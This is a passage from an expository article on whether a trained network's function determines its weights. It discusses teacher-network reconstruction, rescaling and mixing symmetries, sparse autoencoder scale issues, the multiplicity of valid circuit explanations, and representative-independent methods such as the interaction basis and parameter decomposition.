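Teachers trained on images were harder to recover exactly. For a ReLU teacher with 64 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, the reconstruction had about 72 neurons, and the average mismatch in direction corresponded to about 1.7 degrees. For a similar teacher trained on CIFAR-10, the mismatch was about 4 degrees, and the reconstruction had about 123 neurons, nearly twice the true number. The students don't necessarily need the teacher's own training data. In one test, Martinelli and colleagues recovered a teacher trained on MNIST about equally well by recording its outputs on FashionMNIST.

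Most failures on the artificial teachers happened when the teacher had many neurons per input dimension, because the students trained very slowly or settled in poor local minima. In larger networks the loss never reaches exactly zero, so some groups are blurred and some spare neurons remain. Neurons in later layers match the teacher's only at extremely low losses. For deep networks, Martinelli and colleagues therefore reconstruct the first layer, use its outputs as inputs for a new set of students, and repeat. For a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, the reconstruction had four more neurons than the teacher, all in the last hidden layer.

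A student that computes exactly the teacher's function must have neurons wherever that function has a kink, whichever optimizer trained it. Students therefore agree with each other if training finds a good enough fit, so their agreement has a different cause from the preferences discussed in earlier sections.

The method's results match this explanation. For ReLU networks, it groups neurons by direction alone and does not determine a neuron's scale or the side on which it is active. If the teacher computes 6·ReLU(x) with the weights (1, 6), an observer can infer the position of the kink and the product 6 from its students, but the sizes of the students' own weights depend on how they were trained. To infer the teacher's individual weights, 1 and 6, the observer would need to know how the teacher was trained.

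### Reproducible weights and identifiable weights

If every run of a recipe ended at the same weights after relabelling, the weights would be reproducible, but they could still be far from identifiable, because many other weights could compute the same function. In the one-neuron example, gradient flow that starts at (2, 0.1) always ends at (2.88, 2.08). The weights (√6, √6) compute the same function, and gradient flow always ends there if it starts at (0.1, 0.1).

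Even with the scale fixed, repeated training runs can miss weights that compute the same function if the network has spare neurons. For example, suppose a training recipe starts two neurons at exactly (0.1, 0.1) and trains them to compute 6·ReLU(x). The neurons always receive the same gradients, so each ends up contributing 3·ReLU(x). Repeated runs would never produce the unequal shares that give the same function and the same norm.

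Whether separately trained networks end at the same weights matters when researchers use the spread between runs to measure uncertainty about the weights. Rügamer shows that, with unlimited data, uncertainty about a network's outputs can vanish while uncertainty about its weights remains. For the identifiable functions he studies, if the network has no spare neurons and its weights have the smallest norm, only the order of the neurons remains uncertain. A large collection of separately trained networks can represent this uncertainty correctly, because each order is equally likely. With spare neurons, how the neurons share each contribution is also uncertain, and a training recipe that always produces equal shares would hide that uncertainty.

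Reproducibility can also fail when identifiability holds. Two XOR runs that learn different functions end at different weights, even if each function determines its own weights up to relabelling and rescaling. Practical identifiability requires only that networks trained with the same recipe have the same weights, up to those two changes, when they learn the same function.

A few training runs can't establish that all runs end at the same weights. If training reached a second set of weights 14% of the time, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of 20 independent runs reached it.

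## Does a preferred choice of weights settle how the network works?

Knowing which of several equivalent sets of weights training selects doesn't by itself explain how a network works. We must still decide which properties of those weights belong in the explanation, and several explanations can fit even one fixed set of weights. How much the selection matters depends on the symmetry that relates the equivalent sets, because some symmetries only renumber the neurons while others change what each neuron responds to.

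Permutation affects an explanation of the network least, since each neuron keeps its responses and its effect on the output. Rescaling changes the size of a neuron's responses but not which inputs activate it or which do so most strongly. A description based on those strongest inputs therefore still holds after rescaling, but a comparison between neurons may change. Suppose a network computes 6·ReLU(x₁) + 4·ReLU(x₂). Neuron A responds to x₁, with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3. Neuron B responds to x₂, with incoming weight 4 and outgoing weight 1 in one setting, and incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 4 in another. The table compares the neurons at the input (1, 1).

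| Measure | A and B, if B has weights (4, 1) | A and B, if B has weights (1, 4) | Does the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 and 4 | 2 and 1 | Yes |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the activation | 3 and 1 | 3 and 4 | Yes |
| Activation × gradient | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | No |

Rescaling a neuron by s multiplies its activation by s and divides the gradient with respect to that activation by s, so their product stays the same. Zeroing a neuron also has the same effect in both settings, lowering the output by 6 for A and by 4 for B. But adding 1 to B's activation raises the output by 1 in the first setting and by 4 in the second.

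Pruning by weight size has the same problem. If we delete the smaller of the two incoming weights, we lose neuron A in the first setting and neuron B in the second. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a pruning criterion based on whole paths through the network. The products of the weights along the two paths here are 6 and 4 in both settings, so the criterion can't depend on how we scaled the neurons.

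Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models, also have a scale problem. They approximate a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients keeps most of them at zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that training could reduce this penalty indefinitely by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions. For example, a coefficient of 0.02 on a direction of length 100 gives the same result as a coefficient of 2 on a direction of length 1, with a hundredth of the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every direction's length at 1.

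*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a sparsity measure that ignores scale. It divides the sum of a coefficient's absolute values across n inputs by the square root of the sum of their squares, subtracts 1, and divides the result by √n − 1. The values (3, 0, 0, 0) and (30, 0, 0, 0) both score 0, the sparsest possible score, while (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1. If two dictionaries scale their coefficients differently, researchers can't compare those coefficients directly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that changing a coefficient by one unit may be a stronger intervention in one dictionary than in the other.

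These remedies fix the scale inside the autoencoder but not in the network whose activations it reconstructs. If we multiply one ReLU neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the same relative error in reconstructing that activation adds 100 times as much to the usual squared-error loss. An autoencoder trained on the rescaled layer may therefore learn different directions.

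### When mixing changes what a unit represents

Mixing hidden units does more damage because it changes which inputs a unit responds to. Suppose a linear network computes 3x₁ + x₂. If its hidden activity is (x₁, x₂), activation times gradient at the input (1, 1) is 3 for the first unit and 1 for the second. If the hidden activity is (x₁ + x₂, x₂), the output is three times the first unit minus twice the second, and activation times gradient is 6 and −2. The total is 4 in both cases, but the second unit now seems to reduce the output.

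ReLU neurons can also mix in this way if they are active on exactly the same training inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues call such neurons synchronised. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in the data. We can replace the neuron ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and let the next layer subtract ReLU(x₂), without changing any output on the data. The outputs do differ at (2, −1), so the equivalence holds on the data but not on all inputs. Attention heads can mix too. If two heads attend to the same positions in every training text, some of the information that one head carries can move to the other, and their output matrices can undo the change. An explanation that assigns a role to just one of these heads therefore depends on the particular weights.

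An online notebook page, *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), compares this with the "rotation problem" in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. The data determine the space the factors span but not the axes within it, so the analyst must choose the axes before naming them. In a network, training sets the axes, and as we saw with Adam, they can depend on the coordinates in which the optimizer works.

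### What should an explanation describe?

One view is that the trained weights are the real object of study, since they are the only members of the fiber that exist and have a causal history. Someone who fine-tunes a model, prunes it or adds noise to its weights acts on those weights, and we have seen that equivalent weights can react differently to all three. The training history also explains features of the weights that the function can't. In the one-neuron example, the weights (2.88, 2.08) are unequal because gradient flow started at (2, 0.1).

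But a property can be real without helping to explain how the network computes its function. The order of the neurons is as real as any other property of the weights, but nobody thinks it belongs in the explanation. So we need a way to tell which properties do.

According to a second view, only properties shared by all equivalent weights matter, because the rest are partly accidents of the initial weights and the optimizer. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* gives the example of a unit that represents a particular grandmother's face. Equivalent networks may have no such unit, so the page attributes finding one to a lucky initialisation. The argument works best for linear layers, where gradient flow from Gaussian initial weights makes every rotation equally likely.

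Taken literally, though, this view lets us say nothing about the inside of a network beyond what follows from its outputs, because any property shared by every set of weights that computes a function is determined by that function. For some networks, that is still a lot. If the weights of a deep ReLU network are identifiable, its function determines which features each layer computes, up to scale and order. But if the second layer hides the boundary of a first-layer neuron, even the point where that neuron switches on may differ between sets of weights that compute the same function. A more practical version of this view requires explanations to hold only under a stated list of symmetries, such as permutation and rescaling.

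The third view is that the smallest-norm weights are informative because they tie the size of each feature to its role in the function. For instance, under the conditions of Theiss and colleagues, each boundary contributes to the RSM in proportion to how sharply the function bends there. In the example with neurons A and B, the smallest-norm weights are (√6, √6) and (2, 2). The activations at (1, 1) are 2.45 and 2, so the neurons rank in the same order by activation as by their contributions of 6 and 4.

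However, this depends on the units of the inputs. If we record x₁ in centimetres instead of metres, its values are 100 times as large, so the product of A's weights must fall from 6 to 0.06 to give the same output. At the smallest norm, A's activation for the same physical input is 24.5 instead of 2.45, although A still contributes 6 to the output. The sharpness of a bend also does not depend on how often the data reach it. A neuron that switches on only for inputs that never occur can have a large weight in the smallest-norm network.

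This view is useful even if training doesn't select the smallest-norm weights. We can balance a ReLU network's neurons by rescaling them, without changing the network's function or what activates each neuron, and then compare their sizes. For questions about scale, it is therefore only a matter of convenience which of the equivalent sets of weights training selects. The selection matters more when we ask how the actual network would respond to further training or damage, and there the first view is right. Linear and attention layers have no such simple fix, because balancing them still leaves the axes free to rotate.

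### Several explanations for one set of weights

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation allow only one explanation for a given set of weights. They trained small networks on logic tasks and enumerated the candidate explanations, which is impossible for a large network.

Researchers have tested two ways of finding an explanation for how a network works. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then interprets each neuron in it as a logic gate such as AND or OR. An interpretation passes if the gates' values agree with the neurons' activations on every input. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input, replace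 the activations of those neurons with their values from another input, and check that the output changes as it would if the same replacement were made in the algorithm.

One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR on inputs of 0 and 1. It contained 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. Using the second approach, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different mappings between algorithm and neurons. Many of these explanations may be close variants, since two circuits count as different even if only one connection differs. But the two matching algorithms compute XOR through different intermediate steps.

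Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

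### Why selecting weights doesn't remove the ambiguity

A preference for certain weights can remove some of the ambiguity about how a network works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network with three hidden units, v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(x) and v₃ = x, and the output v₁ − v₂ + v₃. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output is x, and either v₁ or v₃ can produce it alone. The smallest-norm weights for this function would eliminate v₁ and v₂, because they cancel, leaving v₃ as the only circuit.

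The same is true of some ambiguities that correspond to symmetries. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that if circuits don't have to be minimal, we can turn one faithful circuit into another by adding a variable that does nothing or by changing the coordinates of a hidden variable. A rule that requires small weights can exclude the added variable and some of the coordinate changes.

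But other ambiguities remain when the weights are unique. Consider a classifier that answers yes when

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5

is positive, and give both neurons incoming and outgoing weights of 1. The function determines these neurons up to order and scale, and the smallest norm fixes the scale. If we test the classifier only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), we can remove either neuron without changing an answer. There are therefore two circuits with no neuron in common, although no other choice of weights remains.

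The ambiguity comes from what a circuit must reproduce. If we also test (1, 0) and (0, 1), removing either neuron causes a mistake. If we require the exact output instead of the right class, removing a neuron causes an error even at (1, 1), where the output falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The researcher chooses the range of inputs and the required accuracy, so no rule for selecting weights can determine them.

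*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of components, so 40 components have about a trillion subsets. With so many subsets, some that share few components must produce nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small differences between these subsets don't change the answer, so they all count as faithful circuits.

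Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for such alternatives in three pretrained language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons using activation times gradient and direct tests, then replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the right one, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

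Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Such alternatives were more common when the model favored its original answer by a small margin (13 of 15 cases) than by a large one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so this difference is only suggestive, though we would expect it if the margin matters.

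A second experiment by Yavuz shows that the choice of intervention also matters. In a smaller model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The model relied on these neurons, but their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. Rescaling the neurons doesn't change the result of either intervention, so the choice among equivalent weights can't explain why the two results differ.

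It is less clear whether different circuits amount to different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and finds circuits that differ in structure but implement the same function. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, the alternative circuits weren't functionally interchangeable. Choosing between two circuits may not matter if they behave alike under every intervention we care about. Otherwise, further tests can tell them apart, and we should run those tests before treating the circuits as equally good.

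Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar response, that explanations may not need to be unique as long as they let us predict and control the network. Classical mechanics, for example, has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. This view is reasonable for many practical purposes. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know which steps a network carries out, because two explanations can agree on everything tested so far and still predict different behaviour on new inputs.

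### Analyses that don't depend on the representative

Instead of asking training to choose a good set of weights, researchers can build an analysis that gives the same result for all the equivalent ones. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed one in 2024, called the interaction basis. It finds new axes for a layer's activations in three steps:

1. Drop the directions in which the activations never vary, then rescale and rotate the rest so that they are uncorrelated and equally strong on average.
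2. Compute how strongly each direction affects the network's output, using gradients averaged over the data, and rotate the axes to line up with the strongest effects.
3. Drop the directions that have no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

Suppose a linear network outputs 3x₁ and x₂, and its inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. If the hidden activity is (x₁, x₂), the first step changes nothing, and the third turns it into (3x₁, x₂). If the hidden activity is (x₁ + x₂, x₂), the first step removes the mixing except for a possible rotation or reflection. The second step undoes the rotation, because the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. The third step then gives (3x₁, x₂) again, apart from the order and signs of the axes.

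The general proof works in the same way. After the first step, any two equivalent linear descriptions of the layer can differ only by a rotation or reflection, and the second step fixes the axes unless two directions have equally strong effects. In the linear network that copies two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, every direction affects the output equally, so neither the method nor minimizing the norm can determine a particular rotation of the hidden layer. The axes also depend on the dataset, because both sets of averages do.

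In a follow-up, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used a version that needs less compute and measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output. In a small image classifier and a transformer trained on modular addition, it isolated the features relevant to the computation better than principal component analysis, which considers only how much the activations vary. In two small language models, it brought no substantial improvement, possibly because the method finds at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, whereas language models may represent many more. An analysis can therefore be independent of the chosen weights and still be hard to interpret.

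Later work from some of the same researchers divides up the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which cites the work on degeneracy as direct inspiration, looks for parts of the weights that we can remove on some inputs without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a newer version to a language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original, chosen so that as few as possible are needed to explain the output on any one input.

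The main requirements on the pieces don't depend on which equivalent weights we start from, so splitting up the trained weights need not mean treating them as the real object. Suppose W₁ is a sum of pieces and a symmetry replaces it with GW₁. We can multiply each piece by G and apply the inverse change to the next layer's pieces. The new pieces add up to the new weights and have the same matrix ranks as before. Removing any of them gives the same output as removing the corresponding original pieces. The search for the pieces can still depend on which equivalent weights we start from, because it penalizes the squared size of whatever the pieces leave out.

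The method also addresses the problem of multiple explanations with a stricter test. Suppose we invented a separate piece for each training input, designed only to give the right output on that input. Each output would then need just one piece, but the pieces would form a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the network works. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when we remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, fully or partly, not only all at once. The invented pieces fail this test because leaving some of the unneeded ones in place would change the output.

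The language model's pieces passed this test only in part. The researchers searched for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would most damage the model's predictions. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change. It was 0.83 after about 20 search steps but 40.2 after 320. Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because such a search can combine many tiny effects that a useful explanation would leave out. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how much robustness to require and have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, so even the strictest version of the method leaves researchers to decide what counts as a good explanation.
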